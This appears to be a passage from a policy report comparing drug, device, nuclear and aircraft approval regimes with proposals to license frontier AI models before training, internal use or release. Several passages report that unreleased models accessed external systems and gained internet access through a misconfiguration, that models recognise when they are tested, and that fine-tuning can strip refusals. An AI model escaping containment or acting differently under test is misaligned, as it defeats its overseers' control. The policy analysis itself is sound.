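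The two companies also differed at first on how many people to admit. In April 2026 only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to make its tools widely available to defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic has since opened its programme to far more applicants. Suppose that 1 approved user in 10,000 would misuse the model and that each organisation has 25 users. Forty organisations would then include 0.1 such users on average, and 5,000 would include 12.5. But the larger group would also find and repair many more weaknesses, and admitting only the largest organisations leaves smaller ones less well defended.

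OpenAI offers a specialist biology model called GPT-Rosalind. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that applicants at launch had to be American enterprises doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure environments. These conditions resemble a hospital's rules for a dangerous drug, but they must also stop attackers who will forge credentials or steal an approved user's account. Hospitals rarely have this problem because nearly all doctors and patients want the treatment to be safe.

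### When a change needs a new approval

A safety decision applies to the product that officials examined, so every regime needs a rule for later changes. In American drug law, the rule depends on the risk the change poses. If a company wants to sell an approved drug for a new disease, or to make a manufacturing change that could substantially affect quality, it files a supplement to its application and waits for approval. For a moderate change, it usually gives 30 days' notice, and the FDA can object. The company can report minor changes once a year. A different active ingredient normally needs a new application.

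Drug companies can also strengthen a warning immediately, while the FDA is still reviewing the change, but they generally need permission to weaken one. This would be a good rule for AI safeguards. Under it, Anthropic could have added its stricter cyber filter in June 2026 without waiting, but would have needed a regulator's agreement before relaxing Fable 5's biology safeguards in August.

Frequent updates complicate the approval of medical devices that use AI. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA had authorised more than 800 such devices by May 2024. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes each kind of change, how the company will make and test it, and what new risks it could bring. For example, a company whose software detects strokes in brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners if it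 still finds at least 95 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test images. The plan would not cover adding tumour detection.

Nuclear operators have a different test, in section 50.59 of the federal regulations. A reactor's licence rests on a safety report, which the operator keeps up to date. Before changing anything the report describes, engineers ask whether the change would:

- more than minimally increase the frequency or the consequences of an accident in the report, or the likelihood or the consequences of an equipment failure;
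- make possible a new type of accident, or a failure with a different result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material;
- depart from the method of calculation that the report used.

If any answer is yes, the operator must get the licence amended before making the change. Otherwise it can make the change without an amendment, but it must keep a written record and send the regulator a summary at least every two years. Replacing a pump with an equivalent one would normally not require an amendment. Replacing several separate controls with copies of one program might, because a single software error could then disable them all.

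Each sector draws the line in a different place:

| Product | The maker can usually change | Needs consent first |
|---|---|---|
| US medicine | Minor manufacturing details; warnings, if it strengthens them | New uses, major manufacturing changes |
| AI medical device | Anything within the approved plan | Significant changes outside the plan |
| US reactor | Anything that passes the 50.59 questions | Anything that fails one, or alters the licence's technical specifications |
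| Aircraft | Minor details, under a procedure the FAA accepts | Changes that could appreciably affect strength, reliability or handling |
| Food additive | Products within the permitted uses and amounts | A new use or a larger amount |
| Certified water pipe | Details that leave the disclosed materials the same | New materials, which the certifier must assess |
| US car | Anything that still meets the standards | Nothing |

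### Updates, fine-tuning and new tools

The nuclear questions transfer to AI better than the nuclear risk figures, because answering them requires knowing whether danger has increased but not how much there is in total. A faster version of a model would pass if its abilities and safeguards were unchanged. Mythos 5.2 would not pass as a small update to Mythos 5.1, because its score rose from 61.7 to 76.3 percent on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and from 78.3 to 89.6 percent on another.

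Regulators should compare each version of a model with the last one they examined in full. If every update made a model 4 percent more useful to attackers, ten updates would make it 48 percent more useful, but a regulator who compared each version only with the one before it might never see a reason to act.

The third nuclear question, about altering a limit, would have covered Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold. An operator that redefines a limit for a reactor barrier must persuade the regulator before relying on the new definition.

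Giving a model new tools can matter more than training it further. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a plug-in that connects the model to scientific software and databases. If a developer went further and let a model order DNA or run laboratory robots, its weights would stay the same, but it could take steps it could previously only describe. That would make a new type of accident possible, in the sense used in nuclear regulation, so it should reopen the approval.

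The risk from fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, is harder to judge by the amount of data. A customer might use a million documents to teach a model a company's writing style, while a few hundred harmful examples could teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the safety tests on each altered model and keep its filters running. A regulator could approve this procedure in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices.

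Such plans will work less well for general-purpose models than for stroke detectors. A stroke detector has one task, and doctors can establish the right answers. Retraining a general-purpose model to write better code might also change how it answers questions about viruses, so a plan would have to require broad tests even for changes that seem narrow. The developer could update the model quickly only if those tests took days rather than months.

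### Conditions after the weights become public

Nearly every condition in the access programmes depends on the developer running the model. Once someone has the weights, they can remove the filters, ignore the seat limit and stop logging conversations. The developer can set conditions in a licence and sue a company that breaks them, but an anonymous attacker has little to fear from a lawsuit. A drug also leaves the company's control when a patient takes it home, but each packet contains a limited number of pills, whereas people can copy weights as many times as they like.

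A regulator would therefore have to decide on publication separately, even for a model it had already approved behind the developer's safeguards. It would need to ask what an attacker could do after cheaply retraining the model and connecting it to common tools, because people could soon be using that version. If that version were too dangerous, no condition on the developer would make publication safe.

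Websites that distribute models offer some control after publication. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposed that these sites remove harmful models and alert regulators to those they couldn't take down. Removing a dangerous model would make it harder to find, which might stop a casual user, but it would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

### The Ada Lovelace and AI Now proposals

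*Safe before sale* was one of the first detailed attempts to apply the FDA's methods to general-purpose models. It drew on interviews with 20 experts and compared AI with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It recommended that developers notify regulators of large training runs, pass outside audits and get approval before putting a model on the market. Some high-risk products built on the model would need a second approval. Developers would also report incidents and near misses, and declare the modifications they planned or could foresee.

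The AI Now Institute took no position on whether the United States needed a new agency. It argued that the FDA's approach suits particular applications best. It reasoned that testers can check a hospital's triage software against a known task, but may find it impossible to list every harm a general model could cause. Vetted access weakens this argument somewhat, since Anthropic can attach conditions to cyber and biology work without listing every other use. Testing only applications would also miss dangers that arise before anyone sells an application, such as theft of the model's weights.

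Governments have since adopted many of the supporting measures, such as the EU's notification duty, California's incident reports and Illinois's audits. But neither the EU nor the United States has adopted the main proposal, a general duty to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

Lawmakers have also largely ignored AI Now's advice to measure benefits as well as risks. The FDA can justify approving a dangerous drug because trials show how much it helps. A regulator deciding whether to give more people access to Mythos would need comparable evidence, such as how many serious software vulnerabilities its approved users had found and fixed, and how many of those they would have missed with Fable.

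## Whether approval before release fits frontier AI

The FDA can approve or refuse a medicine partly because drugs and drug companies meet conditions that AI may not, which Carpenter and Ezell listed in 2024. The regulator must be able to identify the product and its makers, know when firms are developing and testing products, measure the risk with tests, and enforce its rules against people who resist them. In their assessment, frontier AI fell short on most of these conditions, though they added that the industry and the law could change. Both have since changed, and parts of the assessment are out of date.

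### The conditions for approval, two years later

Every patient who takes an approved drug takes the same molecule, so the experiences of thousands of patients are evidence about a single product. An AI model changes when a customer fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, so a report of harm from one version may not apply to another. This is still a problem, but developers now sell more clearly defined packages, such as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and a regulator could approve each one separately. It could not do this for models with published weights, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

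The firms are easier to identify than Carpenter and Ezell feared, who thought cheaper training might produce many small developers that a regulator would struggle to find. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of a regulatory blueprint from OpenAI, counts roughly five frontier labs. By comparison, American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners to supervise thousands of banks. A regulator could easily keep track of five companies, though not of everyone who adapts their models.

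Carpenter and Ezell considered the lack of tests perhaps the most important obstacle. Toxicologists have measured drug-induced liver damage for decades, so drug regulators know where to look for most of the danger. In AI, hacking ability has become easier to demonstrate. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and testers can count and check such findings. But Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less convincing than it was in 2024.

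AI testing is more visible than it was. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that California and the EU require developers to disclose some of their assessments, and that Anthropic has started giving researchers from METR access similar to an employee's. Drug trials are still far more visible than AI tests, which a developer can run without outsiders knowing. A company must register a new drug with the FDA before giving it to people, and hospitals, outside statisticians and funding agencies usually know about the trial too.

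Carpenter and Ezell expected large training runs to be detectable because they use so much computing power, electricity and money. That is still plausible, but a data centre's electricity use doesn't show what a company does with the model after training.

Enforcement was their other main concern. The events of June 2026 showed that the US government can get an American company to switch off a model within hours. It has much less power over foreign developers and copies of published weights. Insurers and pharmacists also help enforce drug law, but nobody does the same when an engineer downloads a model. Insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments from licensed providers, and pharmacists can lose their licences, so a company can't easily build a large business on an unapproved drug.

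### What approval regimes have saved and cost

Accident records from before and after a certification regime began are weak evidence of its effect. Flying became much safer after governments started certifying aircraft, but engines, navigation and pilot training improved at the same time. Thalidomide allows a better comparison, because different countries faced the same drug in the same years, and the United States, which refused to approve it, avoided most of the harm. It is still a single case, and opponents of approval can name useful drugs that reached the United States late.

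Approval also misses some dangers. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2 percent of drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 later left the market, with no difference between the four five-year periods. The reviewers may have been equally good throughout. But reports of side effects increased about ninefold between 1998 and 2011 while prescriptions only doubled, so monitoring may have improved while review became laxer. The withdrawal rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

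Several studies have measured the harm caused by delays in drug approval. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the fee laws. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimate that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000 years of life, based on drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons.

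In that comparison the benefits of speed are at least three times the harm. The margin is less certain in money. Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so the lowest gain is only slightly larger than the highest cost. The life-years are also converted from economic estimates, not counted from patients' records. These studies are good evidence that slow review can lead to deaths. They provide little evidence on whether review should exist, because the FDA required proof of safety and effectiveness throughout.

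Grennan and Town (2020) come closer to measuring the value of the testing itself in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. They studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery, between 2004 and 2013. European certifiers required evidence that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required proof that it worked, which usually meant a large trial. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11, and stents sold in both places reached Europe ten months earlier. But only 20 percent of the stents sold only in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85 percent of those the FDA had approved.

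European doctors seem to have learned from the American trials. While a stent was in an American trial, its use in Europe rose and became steadier, and stents without such a trial showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town estimate from a model of the market that longer trials could have increased the total benefit from stents in Europe by up to 3 to 7 percent, and that American requirements were about right. The change in doctors' behaviour is fairly direct evidence that trials produce useful information, but the percentages depend much more on the model's assumptions. Both systems required proof of safety, so the study can't show what would happen if none were required.

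The stent study also gives reason for caution about releasing AI models first and learning from experience. European doctors learned almost nothing from using stents, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. Grennan and Town estimate that monitoring after sale could bring large gains if it were as informative as a trial. AI developers would have to collect far better records of harm to get that benefit.

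Approval costs burden small firms most. In a survey of mostly young device companies, the average cost of getting a high-risk medical device through the FDA was $75 million, compared with $24 million for the lighter route. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined what happened when the FDA moved established devices from the high-risk route to the lighter one. Patent filings and applications rose by 140 to 315 percent compared with similar devices, with the largest increases among small, inexperienced firms. Serious injuries and malfunctions also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. When the FDA moved simpler devices into its lightest class, which requires little more than registration, these events declined.

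Rogers thinks legal liability explains part of that decline. Companies in the lightest class could no longer defend themselves in court by pointing to the FDA's clearance, so they had more reason to avoid injuries. The safety gains came mostly from large firms, which have more to lose in a lawsuit than a small company that can go bankrupt.

This is stronger evidence of cause than a simple comparison over time, because firms could hardly predict when the FDA would act, and the affected devices had been following the same trends as the others. However, Fiedler notes in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* that applications for the devices leaving the strictest class rose by 2.3 a year from a base of only 0.5, and that the results on harm were mixed and noisy. A moderate increase in injuries could have escaped notice. Rogers also warns that relaxing the rules early, while people are still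 discovering how a product fails, can raise the risk, and frontier AI is at that stage.

Researchers have had more trouble isolating the cost of nuclear regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes over half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. Safety rules may have caused some of that supervision, so the breakdown can't show what the plants would have cost under lighter rules.

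### Delay, incumbents and capture

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against this using the history of beta blockers. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, and allowed its use for high blood pressure and angina only in 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to be too cautious as drug officials, who get blamed when an approved drug kills someone but rarely when a patient dies waiting for one.

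The essay's comparison of time scales is less convincing. It compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to get from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months before a newer AI model replaces an old one. But most of the drug's time is spent on research and trials, and the FDA usually aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application. The federal window for AI is 30 days, or 7 to 10 percent of the time before a model is replaced. Most people could also keep using the previous model while they waited, whereas a patient with an untreated disease may have no alternative. A delay would most hurt people defending computer systems, but a regulator could give them early access, as several developers already do.

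A second objection is that approval protects large companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Rogers' results suggest this criticism would have merit if the rules covered every developer. The framework Anthropic published in June (Anthropic, 2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If a review cost $75 million, as much as approval for a high-risk medical device, it would take less than 7.5 percent of the annual AI research budget of a company that met the spending threshold.

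That protects start-ups until they grow. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it tries to join the frontier. They may cost little compared with training, but waiting for a decision could hurt a new company more than an established one that has other models to sell. Government-funded testing would lower the cost to companies.

Regulated companies may also gain too much influence over the regulator. OpenAI's blueprint would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop tests with the companies it would test. Khan thinks the government could avoid undue influence by hiring its own experts and getting access to the models by law. She recommends public consultation and a stated reason for each rule change, so that outsiders can see who asked for it.

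Officials can misuse a veto too, and limits meant to prevent that can make them more dependent on industry. Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency could block a model only for a listed violation, such as a missing evaluation, or if the developer's assessment or an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked. But if the developer and the evaluator both missed a danger that government scientists had found, the agency would have to allow the model's release. The FAA relied too much on Boeing for its knowledge of the 737 MAX. An AI agency should be able to act on its own tests, provided a court can quickly review its evidence.

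### Rivals abroad and published weights

An American regulator can't refuse permission to a laboratory in China, and people can download a model from another country in minutes if its weights are published. If approval rules slow American companies while rivals catch up, people may end up using equally capable models that no American official has examined.

Carpenter and Ezell take seriously the risk that countries will compete to have the weakest rules, since harm from AI can spread across borders more easily than harm from a bad drug. But they also give a reason not to assume this will happen. European drug regulators used to demand less evidence than the FDA, but they moved towards the American standard over time, and many observers now think Europe is stricter. A country with a large market also has some power over foreign companies, because it can refuse to let them sell there.

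That power doesn't extend to someone who downloads a model for free. The better argument for a domestic rule is that it can give software companies time to repair weaknesses. Suppose open models reach a given hacking ability six months after the leading American one. A controlled release of the American model would give them six months to fix the weaknesses it finds. If open models were only two weeks behind, the same delay to public release would help much less.

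The gap depends partly on what rivals can copy. In July 2026 the US government responded to Chinese AI companies with trade and sanctions measures. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government's complaints were about fraudulent access to American models and chip smuggling, and that neither depends on whether anyone publishes weights. Security rules for American developers would directly address the fraudulent access. Anthropic's framework includes channels for reporting attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk.

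### Whether publishing weights is speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, the requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. In the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share an encryption program. According to Lawfare, a district court ruled in his favour, holding that both his academic paper and his source code were protected speech.

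Lawyers disagree about whether that reasoning covers weights. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of weights as a message, the way programmers can read source code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that even a model's answers aren't well described as one person communicating with another, since the developer may not know or share the opinions in them. An opposing Lawfare essay argues that language models are built from human expression and have a strong claim to be treated as pure speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the Constitution probably doesn't protect weights, but that restricting their open release would still be a form of prior restraint.

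A drug-style system might not survive if the courts chose the stricter view. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film censorship only if the censor decided quickly, a court reviewed the decision promptly and the censor bore the burden of proof. An AI regulator could meet the first two requirements. The third would reverse the burden of proof in approval regulation, which requires the company to prove that its product is safe. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to settle the question. One way to do this, included in Anthropic's framework, is to make the agency sue for an order to stop a release.

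Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that rules that only require AI companies to publish information may also violate the First Amendment, and they describe California as an early test case. The constitutional risk is probably greatest for a ban on publishing model weights and smaller for security rules at a data centre, which regulate what a company does with its equipment.

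### Harm that nobody can recall

The best argument for approval before release is that some harms can't be undone. A recall can't retrieve published weights or take back what an attacker has learned about building a weapon. As with Massengill's elixir, the small amount that a recall misses may be enough to cause a disaster.

A rough calculation shows how the argument depends on the size of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding back a new model for a month costs society $5 billion in lost benefits, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and that review would stop half of the models that would cause one:

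expected saving = 1/2 × chance that the model causes a catastrophe × $1 trillion

The expected saving exceeds $5 billion if the chance is above 1 in 100. It is $50 billion at 1 in 10 but only $50 million at 1 in 10,000, so someone who accepts the lowest estimate should oppose the delay. Much of the dispute about approval is about this probability, which neither side can measure.

Critics of approval often prefer to let courts punish companies that cause harm. Liability encourages care, and Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) show in *Catastrophic Liability* that it can also reinforce voluntary standards. In 1932, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio, although most owners didn't carry one either. But liability works best for harms that a company could survive and compensate for, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Rogers found this problem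 with small device makers, and in a large enough catastrophe every AI developer would be in the same position. The United States caps nuclear operators' liability at the insurance available to the industry, but the cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident could do.

### A 30-day review and four models in seven weeks

On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. At that rate, the company would release about 30 models a year, and testing those alone would occupy the 100 to 1,000 testers that Stein and colleagues' estimate implies. If each review took 30 days, officials would be reviewing two or three of the company's models at any time.

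Longer reviews would be unworkable at this pace. Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. If an AI regulator took that long, about 45 models from one company would be waiting. A regulator could save time by examining a family of models together and testing only what had changed, though finding out what had changed would take some testing. It could also start its review while a model was still in training, as the FAA does before an aircraft is finished. Developers might release fewer models if each needed a review, but users would lose little if the differences between models were small.

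A deadline protects companies from an agency that never decides, but what happens if the agency misses it matters just as much. OpenAI's blueprint would require testing before release, but the agency couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the agency ran out of time. Khan concludes that such a rule is only as strong as the agency's capacity to finish on time. In 1938 Congress similarly allowed new drugs to go on sale if the FDA didn't act by its deadline, and it removed that default in 1962.

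Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. A team led by Carpenter found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved after it. CTV News reported that the agency disputed this and published its own figures, which showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter's team rechecked its statistics and stood by them. The finding is a correlation, and drugs approved under time pressure may have differed from the others. Still, an AI regulator should be able to extend a review for a limited time when a specific test is unfinished, provided it publishes the reason.

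The American drug fees suggest another remedy. They paid for faster review without reducing what companies had to prove, and AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund for government testers. More staff would shorten the queue, but some tests, such as a study of whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory, may take weeks however many officials are available.

### Before training, before internal use or before release

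A review at the point of release comes too late for some dangers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its Critical threshold for hacking. The company had already had the Hugging Face incident around July, when an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). No customer was involved, so a rule about sales would not have applied.

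OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It also isolated its research systems more strictly and extended automatic monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitors. Even so, Lorica reports that in September an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI chose the pauses and safeguards itself, and no regulator had to agree before training resumed.

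Theft is another danger that starts before release, as is the use of a model inside the company. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to help build the next ones, out of regulators' sight. A regulator could require consent at any of three points:

| Consent required | What officials can examine | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
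|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security, computing plans, predicted abilities | Training a model that the company can't protect or contain | The model doesn't exist yet, so predictions may be wrong |
| Before internal use | The model itself, in isolation | Giving a dangerous model access to company systems and research | Officials need access inside the company, and research slows down |
| Before release | The model with its safeguards and access rules | Misuse by customers, publication of dangerous weights | Misses theft and accidents during development |

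Before training, officials can judge a data centre's security much better than they can judge a model's future abilities. Permission to train should therefore depend mainly on whether the company could contain and protect a model somewhat stronger than it expects. Refusing permission because of a predicted ability would be harder to justify, since the prediction could easily be wrong.

Approval before internal use has received less attention, but it would cover the period when OpenAI's incidents happened. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, thinks it is reasonable in principle to evaluate a model before a company uses it to develop its successor. He doubts the company's own assessment would be enough. He is less persuaded by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before that internal use, because ordinary customers don't give a model access to a laboratory's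 training systems. Such a rule would also expose the public to a model before its developer had permission to rely on it.

It is hard to decide when internal use begins, because developers test a model repeatedly during training, often with tools that let it run code. A practical rule could require consent before a model gets access to the internet or to systems that control research, and let the company test it freely in an isolated environment until then. The power to block "deployment" that Anthropic has proposed might cover internal use, since its framework uses the word for both internal and external use, but a law would have to say so clearly.

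The earlier checks would not replace the one at release. A model that is safe when a few hundred employees use it may be dangerous when a billion people do, and the developer's safeguards are not final until release.

### Certifying against a harm that has never happened

Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about AI. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. In the second, often called radical uncertainty, they can't complete the list. Drug regulators face less of both because they have a long record of how medicines injure people.

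A clean record gives little reassurance about rare disasters. If developers had released 50 frontier models without a catastrophe, the true risk could still be as high as about 6 percent per model, at the usual 95 percent confidence. That limit holds only if the next model resembles the previous 50, but developers build new models to do more than earlier ones.

Certification can still be useful when officials can describe a harm but can't yet calculate its probability, as was once the case in nuclear regulation. An AI regulator could specify threats such as an attempt to steal the weights, a request for help with a weapon or an agent trying to leave its test environment, and require the developer to show that its safeguards would stop each one. The developer could do this without estimating probabilities, but the regulator still wouldn't know how much risk remained.

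When an outcome takes too long to observe, drug regulators can also rely on a substitute measure. The FDA often approves a drug because it shrinks tumours or lowers blood sugar, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Researchers can later check whether these substitutes predicted survival. Scores on AI tests are substitutes too, and researchers can check some of them, for example by comparing hacking scores with success against real networks. But they can't check whether a score predicts a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

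Dangers that nobody has imagined are even harder to test for. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators ran stress tests on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices, so passing them gave false comfort. Teams that attack an AI model to find its weaknesses have the same limitation, because they mostly try what someone has already thought of.

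For such dangers, a regulator can limit the harm from a surprise by approving a small release first, requiring close monitoring, and allowing wider access only if nothing alarming happens. This helps with problems that give some warning or grow with use, but not if the first serious failure is catastrophic, or once the model's weights are public.

Refusing every model because it might do something unimaginable would not be sensible either, since the same reasoning would rule out almost any new technology. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest response just because someone can describe a horrific outcome. They also want regulators to consider how people would respond to the danger. A regulator could reasonably refuse a model over a specific, plausible route to irreversible harm that the developer couldn't show it had blocked, even if nobody could quantify the risk. If the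 regulator approved the model, the certificate should list the dangers officials had tested for, so that buyers didn't assume it covered others.
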